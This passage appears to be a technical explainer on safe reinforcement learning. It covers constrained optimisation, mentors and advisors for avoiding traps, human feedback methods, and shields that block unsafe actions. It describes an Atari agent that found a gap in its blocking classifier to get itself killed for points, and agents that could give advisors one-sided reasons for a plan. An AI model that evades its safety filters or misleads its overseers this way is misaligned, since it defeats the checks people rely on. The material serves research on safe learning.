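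Any step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, whatever the robot touched. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per run. The researchers tested CPO, two ordinary algorithms (TRPO and the simpler PPO), and versions of those two with a multiplier. The first two robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds for each environment.

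The results below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and training cost is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
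| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods eliminated almost all the excess cost but also most of the return. CPO kept much more of the return, but more than half of the excess cost remained. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below any policy that meets it, so by their standard the multiplier methods did better.

The results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. With a multiplier, TRPO kept about 39% of its ordinary return on the simplest robot but only 8% on Doggo, and PPO's return on Doggo was zero. Ordinary TRPO and PPO could both teach Doggo to walk, so the constrained methods' difficulty was in learning to walk safely.

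This experiment doesn't test whether a limit works better than a penalty. Ordinary PPO and TRPO were trained without the costs, so nothing in their training discouraged entering the hazards. A fairer test of the reward-only design would have included a fixed penalty, tuned as carefully as the other algorithms' settings. Ray and colleagues cite earlier papers in which fixed penalties went wrong, but the Safety Gym comparison adds no evidence about fixed penalties.

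### Conflicting accounts of CPO

Ray and colleagues say their result contradicts the 2017 paper, and OpenAI describes it as "overturning a previous result in the field". Joshua Achiam, the 2017 paper's lead author, worked on both papers. Some later papers still repeat the original ranking. For example, *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) says, citing the 2017 paper, that CPO generally enforces constraints better than multiplier methods without giving up much return.

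The 2019 result is stronger evidence about difficult tasks. Ray and colleagues think their environments are harder than those previously used to test CPO, and they attribute its violations to approximation errors. But they left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version of CPO used to shape its costs. They tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best. CPO may be the better method on simpler tasks, where its approximations are more accurate, so neither ranking should be assumed to hold for all tasks.

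### Penalties that begin below the limit

Recent work has returned to penalties to make constrained learning more stable. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue that many penalty methods act only after the agent has broken the limit. This abrupt change can make learning unstable. In their method, IP3O, the penalty starts before the agent breaks the limit and changes gradually.

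If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, IP3O subtracts η × f(x) from the agent's objective, where η is a fixed weight and

- f(x) = x when x is 0 or more;
- f(x) = α × (e^(x/α) − 1) when x is below 0.

When the cost is below the limit, f is negative, so the agent gets a small bonus. The bonus levels off as the cost falls, which is meant to stop the agent from becoming so cautious that it neglects the task. The setting α controls how far below the limit the bonus continues to matter.

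This differs from a crash penalty in the reward because the program applies f to the policy's average cost, so it still needs a separate cost and a limit. Because f is curved, it can also make a mixture of routes better than either route alone, which no ordinary reward can do for the warehouse robot.

Suppose the designer counts crashes per 100 trips, so that the limit is 5 and the correct multiplier is 0.6. With η = 1.2, the robot does best at about 4.65 crashes when α = 0.5 and about 4.3 when α = 1. The margin below the limit is α × ln(η ÷ 0.6).

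Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that their penalty has the same solution as the original constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the correct multiplier. The robot is a counterexample, since the best policy within the limit has exactly 5 crashes per 100 trips. The proof fails for policies just inside the limit, where the bonus can be larger than the proof allows. The margin may help in practice, because cost estimates are noisy. But η still has to be large enough, since the robot would take the short route every time if η were below 0.6.

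The researchers compared IP3O with eight constrained methods, including CPO and PPO with a multiplier, on three sets of simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. IP3O had the lowest violations overall on two of the sets. On the third, an updated version of Safety Gym, its violations were slightly higher than the best method's, and its policies frequently exceeded the limit.

Hazra and colleagues had set α to 0.5 and 1 on the first two sets and to 0.1 on the third. In separate tests on two running robots, lowering α to 0.1 increased the reward but led to frequent violations, while 0.5 gave the best balance. They present α as a way to tune the level of safety. This tuning weakens the main argument for a limit, which was that the designer could choose an outcome without finding the right trade-off by trial and error.

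### A task made only of constraints

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) goes to the opposite extreme from a reward-only design by setting the task reward to zero and describing the whole task as constraints. Each constraint has its own multiplier, so the algorithm sets all the weights that a designer would normally tune by hand. As before, the agent learns from a weighted sum at each moment.

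They tested the method on Tachyon 3, a Sony robot with six telescopic legs that has to stand up from an arbitrary pose. There were five kinds of constraint:

- at the end, every joint must be within a very small distance of its target;
- the robot must never fall over;
- its body must never touch the floor;
- no leg may swing faster than 2 radians per second;
- at the end, the body must be level.

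The first kind applies separately to 12 joint angles and positions. The designer can state each requirement in physical units or as a probability, without deciding how much reward to give for keeping the body level compared with moving a leg slowly.

Ishihara and colleagues compared their method with five ordinary rewards they wrote, each combining a score for the robot's pose with a penalty of 1 for falling. For fairness, they gave their method only the constraints on final pose and falling. The robot reached the upright pose with these constraints but not with any of the five rewards. A policy trained in simulation with all five kinds of constraint worked on the real robot without further training, from all 19 starting poses they tried.

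Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work. The five rewards also measured the pose differently from the constraints, so the experiment can't show whether the adjustable weights or the choice of measurements made the difference. Training a new agent on the constraints with fixed weights would be one way to find out. The learning algorithm also mattered, since PPO with a multiplier failed to learn the task from the same constraints, while two other multiplier methods succeeded.

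The researchers also added the constraints one at a time and averaged each result over 10 runs. When they added the rule against touching the floor, contact fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the fastest leg movement rose from about 3 to 9 radians per second. No constraint yet limited leg speed, and adding one brought the maximum down to about 1.1. A set of constraints can therefore leave out a danger, just as a reward can.

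The robot also did not meet every constraint exactly. With all five constraints in place, its body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. When the limit is zero, the cost can never fall below it, so the ordinary rule can raise the multiplier λ after an accident but can never lower it. The multiplier then works much like a penalty that grows until the accidents stop.

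Some tasks don't fit this form. Ishihara and colleagues give the example of making a robot walk as fast as possible, which has no target to meet. They suggest combining constraints with a reward for these tasks.

### What a limit tells the designer

A separate cost lets the designer see harm that can be hidden when penalties are merged into the return. With a crash penalty of 60, the warehouse robot's two routes both have a return of −8, although one leads to a crash on 10% of trips and the other never does. An engineer who saw only the return couldn't tell them apart. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost, because an agent can end up with a safe policy after behaving dangerously while learning it.

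A Safety Gym robot that stayed exactly at the limit throughout 10 million training steps would still make unsafe contact on 250,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues note that neither of the two leading multiplier methods they discuss can guarantee that the agent stays within its limit during training.

The limit also applies only to the average cost across runs. A robot that makes no unsafe contacts on nine runs and 250 on the tenth averages 25 per run, the same as a robot that makes 25 on every run. Designers can instead limit the probability of a very bad run, the average cost of the worst runs, or the cost in each state. Safety Gym doesn't specify which kind of limit to use, but its standard test limits the average across all runs.

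Another problem is that the standard test counts all unsafe contacts towards the same limit, so a robot can touch fewer vases and hit more moving objects without changing its total. Safety Gym also reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, so a designer could give each one its own limit. The designer would then have to choose several limits, but would no longer have to decide how many broken vases are as bad as one collision.

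## Human advice about dangers the agent has not met

An agent that learns from a penalty or a cost usually has to run into a danger before it can learn to avoid it. That doesn't work when the danger is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover.

Suppose the warehouse robot moves to a new building with 100 unmarked doors. Each door has a 1% chance of opening onto an empty lift shaft, and a robot that falls in stays there for good. If the robot has to try every door, it survives with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A penalty of 6 million points for falling would not improve these odds any more than a penalty of 60, because the robot receives it only after falling. A separate cost signal for falling would also arrive too late. A caretaker who knows the building could point out the shafts before the robot opened any doors.

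The robot might not have to try every door. If it already believes that each one has a 1% chance of opening onto a shaft, a large penalty will make it leave them all shut, including any that lead to a short cut. The case for outside advice therefore depends on how much an agent has to explore to do well.

### Why some traps defeat every learner

Researchers often measure learning by regret, which is how much less reward an agent can expect to collect than the best policy would. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but a single visit to a trap can make that impossible.

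*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns 1 point at every step, while action *b* sends the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, either first action will leave it stuck at 0 in one of them, and tossing a coin gives it a 50% chance of getting stuck in each world. The reward describes the goal perfectly, but the agent receives it only after acting, which is too late if it chose wrong.

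Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent returns to the start after each run. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed under these assumptions for a broad enough range of environments keep exploring, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Other researchers compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current position, so their measure does not count the loss when a robot falls down a lift shaft and cannot get out.

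### Curiosity and the cat

Even that lenient measure can require fatal exploration, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove. Their main theorem has three premises:

1. The agent has to cope with any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The environment never has to restart, and what happens next can depend on the entire past.
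2. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still achievable from its current position, with probability 1.
3. There is no "Heaven" in the agent's actual environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's expected future reward doesn't keep returning arbitrarily close to the maximum.

These premises imply that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power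 before it could no longer harm itself.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action forever, as long as the circumstances for it keep recurring. Suppose the agent stops trying one after a finite number of attempts. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but there one more attempt would bring maximum rewards forever. Without that attempt, the agent would fall permanently short of the best value in that environment, which would violate the second premise.

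The rest of the argument extends the calculation for the doors to an unlimited number of attempts. If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The second premise is the weakest as a description of any agent people would want to build, because few designers need a robot that would eventually do as well as possible in every computable world. The conclusion also covers some harmless cases. If an engineer bricks up the lift shafts, falling into one becomes inaccessible, but the robot is not incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues treat the result as a reason to give up asymptotic optimality as a goal.

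They also show how an agent that learns only from reward can sensibly stop exploring. In their example, one action always earns half a point. The other earns nothing until some unknown time, after which it earns 1 point forever, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never earn a point rises to 102/103. Trying again would lower the expected value below 0.5, so the agent keeps taking the action that earns half a point.

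So the theorem doesn't rule out a cautious reward-only agent. Such an agent gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy, and its safety depends on its initial beliefs. For example, a robot that starts out confident that all the doors are safe will still walk through one that opens onto a shaft.

### A mentor who does the exploring

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. Otherwise, it takes the actions that maximise expected reward given its current beliefs about the environment.

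Mentee decides when to hand over control by estimating how much it would learn. It starts with probabilities for many possible environments and many possible mentor policies. For each number of steps m, it calculates how much watching the mentor for m steps should change those probabilities. If V is that expected information and η is a fixed setting, the score for m steps is

the lower of 1 and η × V ÷ m.

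The probability of deferring is a weighted average of these scores, including some from recent steps. A single step has a weight of 1/2, two steps 1/6, three steps 1/12 and so on.

The agent has two guarantees, which hold with probability 1 if rewards far in the future count for little enough:

- The probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.
- In the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's would be from the same position.

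The first holds because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite. If Mentee kept expecting to learn a fixed amount from the mentor, it would eventually learn more than there was to know. The second holds because an agent with little left to learn from the mentor can predict accurately how well the mentor's policy would do, so it will switch to that policy if its own plan is worse.

Neither guarantee ensures safety. Mentee explores safely if the mentor is safe, but it can still enter a trap while following its own plan if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The second guarantee would then hold trivially, because the mentor could do no better from inside the trap.

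In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of its steps. The result shows that an agent can learn to act safely from a mentor who is bad at the task, but not how Mentee would perform with a mentor who sometimes misses a trap.

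### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has a stronger guarantee, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning, so losses from falling into a trap count against the agent. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. The advisor then chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and its result.

Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", which means that in every state the advisor

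- never takes an action that destroys long-term value;
- takes an action that is optimal in the long term with probability greater than ε, which can be small.

An earlier version required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed that condition to allow an advisor who picks at random among the safe actions, as long as the advisor picks each one with probability greater than ε.

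The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both an environment and how the advisor would behave in it. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

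Suppose the robot faces two doors and knows that exactly one hides a shaft. It would try the left door, but under one of its two hypotheses that door is fatal and a sane advisor would never use it. So the robot delegates the choice to the advisor, who goes left. This rules out that hypothesis, and the robot can use the left door from then on. Delegating once solves the two-worlds problem without the robot having to see the shaft.

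Kosoy proves that the total loss and the number of delegations grow more slowly than the agent's planning horizon. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on its total loss grows by a factor of 8, so the bound on its loss per step halves, and the bound on delegations doubles.

These bounds are much less useful when the agent has many hypotheses, because both grow faster than the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. In the building with 100 doors, listing every combination of safe and unsafe doors takes about 10^30 hypotheses, which would make the bounds too loose to be useful for any realistic horizon. Kosoy expects that bounds could instead be based on the number of states and actions. The theorem also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

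### Dangers hidden in a complicated plan

Advisors may not recognise a danger that they don't understand. For example, an agent might design a device that would do irreversible damage, but whose plans look harmless to its advisor. Asking the advisor to approve the plans wouldn't prevent the damage.

Delegation partly addresses this problem, because the advisor acts instead of reviewing the agent's proposals. A caretaker who would never rewire a lift doesn't need to know what would happen if the robot did. The agent sees that the advisor never takes such actions and avoids them too. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous.

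With this protection, the agent also gives up any safe plan that its advisor would never carry out. The protection is weaker against plans made of ordinary steps. Suppose the robot has done most of the rewiring through moves that each looked routine, and then delegates to the caretaker. The caretaker now has to know that pressing the call button, which was safe yesterday, is fatal today. The definition of a sane advisor requires this because it covers every state the agent could create, including states no advisor has seen.

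One possible remedy is for the advisor to write down reasons before doing anything complicated. The agent would then have to give reasons that the advisor could have written. But the agent could still list every argument for its plan and leave out the arguments against it.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Kosoy's proof covers only environments with a finite number of states, but a robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore let the agent apply what it has learned to similar states. They assume that advice becomes less reliable in proportion to the distance between two states:

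|result of the right action in s − result of using advice from s′ in s| ≤ L × distance between s and s′.

Here L is a constant, and the results are probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the distance measure has to distinguish the two spots.

An ordinary learning algorithm proposes each action. The agent takes the action if the mentor has already recommended it in a state close enough to the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions of what the mentor would do.

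The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. The newer result also covers reward. The agent's average loss compared with the mentor falls towards zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The agent and mentor are compared from the same initial state, so an agent that fell into a trap the mentor avoided would count as a failure.

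The agent never observes a reward, which makes this almost the reverse of a reward-only design. It learns about the task and its dangers only from the mentor's choices, so its performance is guaranteed only to be close to the mentor's. Kosoy's agent does see rewards and can therefore approach the best policy even with a poor advisor.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their bound on the number of questions grows with the running time T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a state. Ignoring constants, that gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, 100,000 when n is 2, and 530,000, or more than half the steps, when n is 10. If the state is a camera image, n is in the thousands. Starting the agent with recorded data could reduce the questions considerably.

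The agent also needs a reliable way to measure how unfamiliar a state is, which is still an unsolved problem. If a robot's vision system treats the edge of a stairwell as similar to a painted line, the robot will apply advice about the line and walk over the edge without asking for help.

### Demonstrations and answers

The form of the advice affects which dangers it can describe. In a demonstration, the agent watches someone perform the task. This is safe if the person is careful, but careful people avoid danger, so the recording may contain no examples of it. A robot that has only seen people use the long route has learned nothing about the stairs, and may not have learned what to do if it ends up beside them.

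Demonstrations can still teach safety for new tasks, even if the agent doesn't know what the people were trying to achieve. Suppose two drivers steer the robot on different jobs, and each crashes in at most 5% of runs. If the robot tosses a coin before each run to decide which driver to copy, its expected crash rate is the average of theirs, so it is also at most 5%. The same holds for any number of drivers, mixed in any proportions. The robot can therefore search these mixtures for the one that earns the most reward on a new job in the same building, without learning how bad a crash is. However, it can't use a safe shortcut that no driver took, and it relies on every driver having kept to the limit.

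Answers to the agent's own questions can cover situations that nobody thought to demonstrate, but the agent has to know when to ask. Cohen and colleagues list several rules from earlier work. One is to ask when the estimated values of the best and worst actions are close together. The warehouse robot would not ask under this rule, because before its first crash it estimates −2 for the short route by the stairs and −8 for the long one, which are clearly different. Another rule is to ask when no familiar state resembles the current one. Under that rule, the robot would ask the first time it came near the stairs.

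### Remarks as rewards and remarks as evidence

A supervisor can also comment on what the agent has just done, but turning those comments into points can create the same kind of loop as the 5-point hint on the long route. If the robot gains 3 points whenever the supervisor praises it for turning back from the stairs, it earns one point overall from every trip to the stairs and back.

Policy shaping avoids this by treating each remark as evidence about which action is right. Let C be the probability that a remark is correct, and let Δ be the number of times the supervisor has approved of an action in a given state minus the number of times the supervisor has objected. If the remarks are independent and the odds were even to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

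probability that the action is right = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one approval gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. The program multiplies this figure by the probability that the agent would have chosen the action from its own experience, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. More approval makes the agent more certain but doesn't add to its reward, so the agent gains nothing by seeking it.

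Suppose the robot's own experience would lead it to take the short route 90% of the time, and the supervisor has said nothing about the long one. After two objections to the short route, the robot takes it about half the time, and after four, about 7% of the time. The supervisor never has to decide how many points an objection is worth. In the earlier arrangement, each objection deducted 5 points, but the short route still scored higher and the robot kept using it.

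Policy shaping can also go wrong when a supervisor repeats a mistake, because the formula treats each remark as independent evidence. If the supervisor wrongly believes that a door is safe and says so ten times, then with C = 0.8 the odds in favour of the door become about a million to one.

Advice about actions can also go out of date. If builders close the long route, the robot can't tell from an objection to the short route where to go instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, prefer to learn a person's reward function, partly because, they argue, it transfers better to new environments than a model of which actions the person would choose or how good the person thinks each action is.

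### Labels on imagined behaviour

The method that Reddy and colleagues developed, ReQueST, asks people about behaviour that hasn't happened. It has three steps:

1. A program learns from recorded behaviour how the environment works, so that it can generate imaginary runs.
2. A person labels each transition in these runs as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the program turns the predictions into rewards.
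3. An agent plans its actions to maximise the learned reward.

The program generates four kinds of imaginary run: those on which the networks disagree, those with high predicted rewards, those with low predicted rewards, and those unlike any it has shown before. The high-reward runs reveal loopholes, because the person can see what the agent would consider excellent behaviour and correct it. The low-reward runs provide examples of danger, which are usually rare in real data.

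One experiment used a flat map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner far from the trap. For the final test, it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap. The comparison methods collected labels only on states the agent had visited, so they never learned that the trap existed, and their agents failed on 75% of test runs. ReQueST learned to identify every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

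Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that methods limited to real experience would fail. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and in some cases did worse. A simulated user supplied the labels from the true reward function, and the researchers hand-coded the rules of movement. The experiment therefore shows the value of asking about places the agent hasn't visited, but gives little evidence about whether people would label those places correctly.

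Choosing the questions carefully mattered less on this map, where the program also learned by asking about random positions, but more slowly. It mattered more in a car-racing game with images, where removing the low-reward runs did the most harm.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), a later study of the same method, used real human feedback and reported about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically requires. The remaining harm can come from recording behaviour in the first step, so it could be close to zero if people can avoid danger while they provide the recordings. The method needs people who can recognise unsafe states, but nobody has to write a rule that defines them. It was still unclear whether the method works on real robots.

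### Back into a reward, or into a separate cost

In ReQueST, the learning system receives human labels separately from the reward, but the acting agent learns about danger only through the reward. This suggests that a reward-only agent can avoid dangers it has never met, provided people helped produce the reward.

The designer must still choose how many points each label is worth. In the navigation task, a good transition was worth 1 point and an unsafe one −10. In the racing game, the values were 10 and −1, to keep the car from being too cautious. If the networks give a transition a 90% chance of being unsafe and a 10% chance of being good, its reward in the racing game is 10 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.1. That is higher than the 0 points for a transition that is certainly neutral, so the conversion into points cancels the person's warning even though the networks predicted it correctly.

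A designer could avoid this by using the predicted chance of danger as a separate cost with its own limit. Low and Kumar's TRACES, which also learns a cost from labels, needs only one label per run. For 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, that means 1,000 labels instead of the million needed to label every step. But if the runs take place in the real world, any harm has already happened by the time someone labels them.

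Ray and colleagues conjecture that a safety signal kept separate from the reward is easier to reuse. ReQueST's tests give this only partial support, because they changed where the agent started but kept the same task and dangers. But ReQueST's labels distinguish danger from success until the program converts them into rewards, so a designer could keep what was learned about danger and replace the rest.

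### The price of advice

Even occasional advice takes a lot of someone's time. If a robot takes one step per second for eight hours and defers as often as Mentee did, its mentor has to control it for about 32 minutes. Those minutes are scattered through the day, so the mentor has to be available throughout. Labels on imagined behaviour are more convenient, because people can provide them before the robot starts work.

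An advisor's errors matter most when there are traps. A sane advisor never enters one, but suppose a real advisor does so once in every 1,000 delegations. The robot's chance of surviving 1,000 delegations is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, the same as if it had tried all 100 doors itself. Asking less often reduces this risk but makes the robot rely more on its own judgement.

Advisors' knowledge is also limited. Cohen and colleagues say that an agent learning to fly needs a pilot and one learning surgery needs a surgeon. Reddy and colleagues doubt that people could usefully judge behaviour in very long and complex tasks, such as running a public transport system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. In such cases an advisor may say nothing because the plan is safe or because the danger is outside the advisor's experience, and the agent can't tell which.

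Cohen and colleagues think that if a mentor can reliably recognise risky actions as they arise, it is better to let the mentor block those actions and otherwise leave the agent alone.

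## Blocking unsafe actions from outside the agent

A shield, also called a safety filter, doesn't need the agent to ask for help or to follow advice. It works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield checks it against a written rule, a model that predicts what would happen next, or a classifier trained on labelled examples.
3. If the action passes, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the shield substitutes a safe action.
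4. The agent learns from the reward and the state that follow.

The designer's last step is to choose what the agent's record of a blocked action contains. This choice determines whether the agent learns to be safe or the blocking only prevents accidents.

### What the robot learns from a block

Suppose a shield blocks any move towards the stairs and sends the warehouse robot along the long route. The robot gets its original reward of −1 per step, with no crash penalty, and its estimate for each route starts at 0.

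| What the record shows after a block | Estimate for short route | Estimate for long route | What the robot keeps proposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, usual reward | −8 | −8 | Either |
| Short route, usual reward and a 1-point penalty | −9 | −8 | Long route |
| Long route, usual reward | 0 | −8 | Short route |

In the first case, the robot isn't told about the block, so the short route seems to take 8 steps and the robot has no reason to prefer either route. If the designer removes the shield and the robot proposes each route half the time, it will crash on about 5% of runs. If it also keeps learning, it will soon find that the short route takes only 2 steps and will use it every time.

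In the second case, a penalty of 1 point is enough, whereas a crash penalty had to exceed 60. With the shield on, the robot no longer saves 6 steps by proposing the short route, and it receives the penalty every time it proposes that route instead of on one run in ten. If the designer later turns off the blocking but still penalizes the robot for setting out towards the stairs, the penalty has to exceed 6.

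In the third case, the record is accurate but never includes the short route. The robot's estimate for that route stays at 0, so the robot proposes it on every run and would take it as soon as the shield was gone. A lower starting estimate or a learning rule that ignores forbidden actions would avoid this.

The robot doesn't crash in any of the three cases while the shield is on, so counting accidents can't show whether the policy behind the shield is safe.

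### Blocking and penalties on the same games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) compared blocking with penalties alone on three Atari games. For about the first four hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.

The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They set it to block too often rather than too rarely, since a single missed catastrophe would count as a failure.

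The comparison agent received penalties for catastrophes, but nothing stopped it from causing them after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a run. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so that game is a weaker test of penalties. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

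| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Penalty alone | Blocking and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Fewer, but they never stopped | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | Fewer, but they never stopped | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Fewer, but they never stopped | 0.0001 per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

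Saunders and colleagues traced the failure of the penalty in Pong to the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. The blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games. Making it always choose its top-rated action didn't help alone. When they stopped it from learning, attempts fell to about 3 in 1,000 games, and with both changes they fell to zero. During learning, the probability that the agent gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

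So the blocked agent hadn't become reliably safe either, and it needed the Blocker for as long as it kept learning. It also received the same kind of penalty as the comparison agent. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of adding blocking to a penalty, but gives little evidence about blocking alone.

### An agent that found a gap in its shield

Road Runner was harder because the reward conflicted with safety. An agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying to repeat the level, and deaths were rare at first.

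After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to get killed. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, but not to zero. A classifier that is accurate on past behaviour may therefore fail later, because an agent that gains from unsafe actions will keep using any method that gets them past the classifier.

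The labelling was cheap only because the catastrophes were simple and frequent. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a person had to watch for a little over 4 hours to collect 120 examples of catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe in every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, only about one in 100,000 observations was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching. They suggested seeking out catastrophes early in training, or calling the person only when the agent gets close to danger or enters unfamiliar territory.

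### A shield with a proof

A designer who has a model of the danger can prove in advance that a rule is safe. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses a theorem prover to check such rules before training starts and combines them with a neural network that finds dangerous objects in camera images.

One of their examples is a vehicle approaching an obstacle. It may choose acceleration a only if

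distance − margin > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B),

where v is its speed, T the time until its next decision and B its braking power. The first two terms on the right give the distance it covers before it can decide again, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. The margin allows for error in locating the obstacle.

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second, chooses an action every half second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It is 1.8 metres from the stairs and must stop at least 0.1 metres before them, which leaves 1.7 metres. If it speeds up at 1 metre per second squared for the next half second and then brakes, it will travel 1.75 metres before stopping, so the shield blocks that action. If it keeps a constant speed for the half second and then brakes, it will travel only 1 metre, so the shield allows it.

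The researchers tested the method on tasks where the best-scoring policy is safe and tasks where it isn't. They compared it with ordinary PPO without a shield. The figures are medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, shielded | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects and avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
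| Follow another car at a safe distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the first task, the reward already subtracted a point for touching a forbidden object. With this penalty, PPO matched the shielded agent's final score, but it took 7,500 unsafe actions during training.

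An agent can exploit the cleaning task by hitting obstacles, because each collision removes the obstacle and leaves a random number of new messes that the agent can clean up for more reward. The shield blocked every collision, but the test gives little evidence of how much a skilled agent could gain from this exploit, because both agents struggled with the task and PPO ended with the lower score.

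Hunt and colleagues prove that the shielded agent stays safe under four assumptions. The object detector must be accurate to within the margin, the agent must start in a safe state, it must always have at least one safe action available, and the models of the environment and of the agent's possible actions must be correct. They call these assumptions mild, but each can fail in a real warehouse. For example, a robot on a wet floor may brake less sharply than the model predicts, and the proof would then no longer apply.

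### Training an agent to manage without its shield

Some shields rely on a person or on heavy computation that is available only during training, so the agent must eventually act without the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method that prepares the agent for this. The shield compares the risk of each proposed action with the risk of following a known backup policy. If the action is too much riskier, the backup policy takes over and steers the agent to safety.

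In the agent's training data, however, the run ends at the block with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards in this method are between 0 and 1, so a block is worse than any other outcome, and a standard learning algorithm can learn to avoid it.
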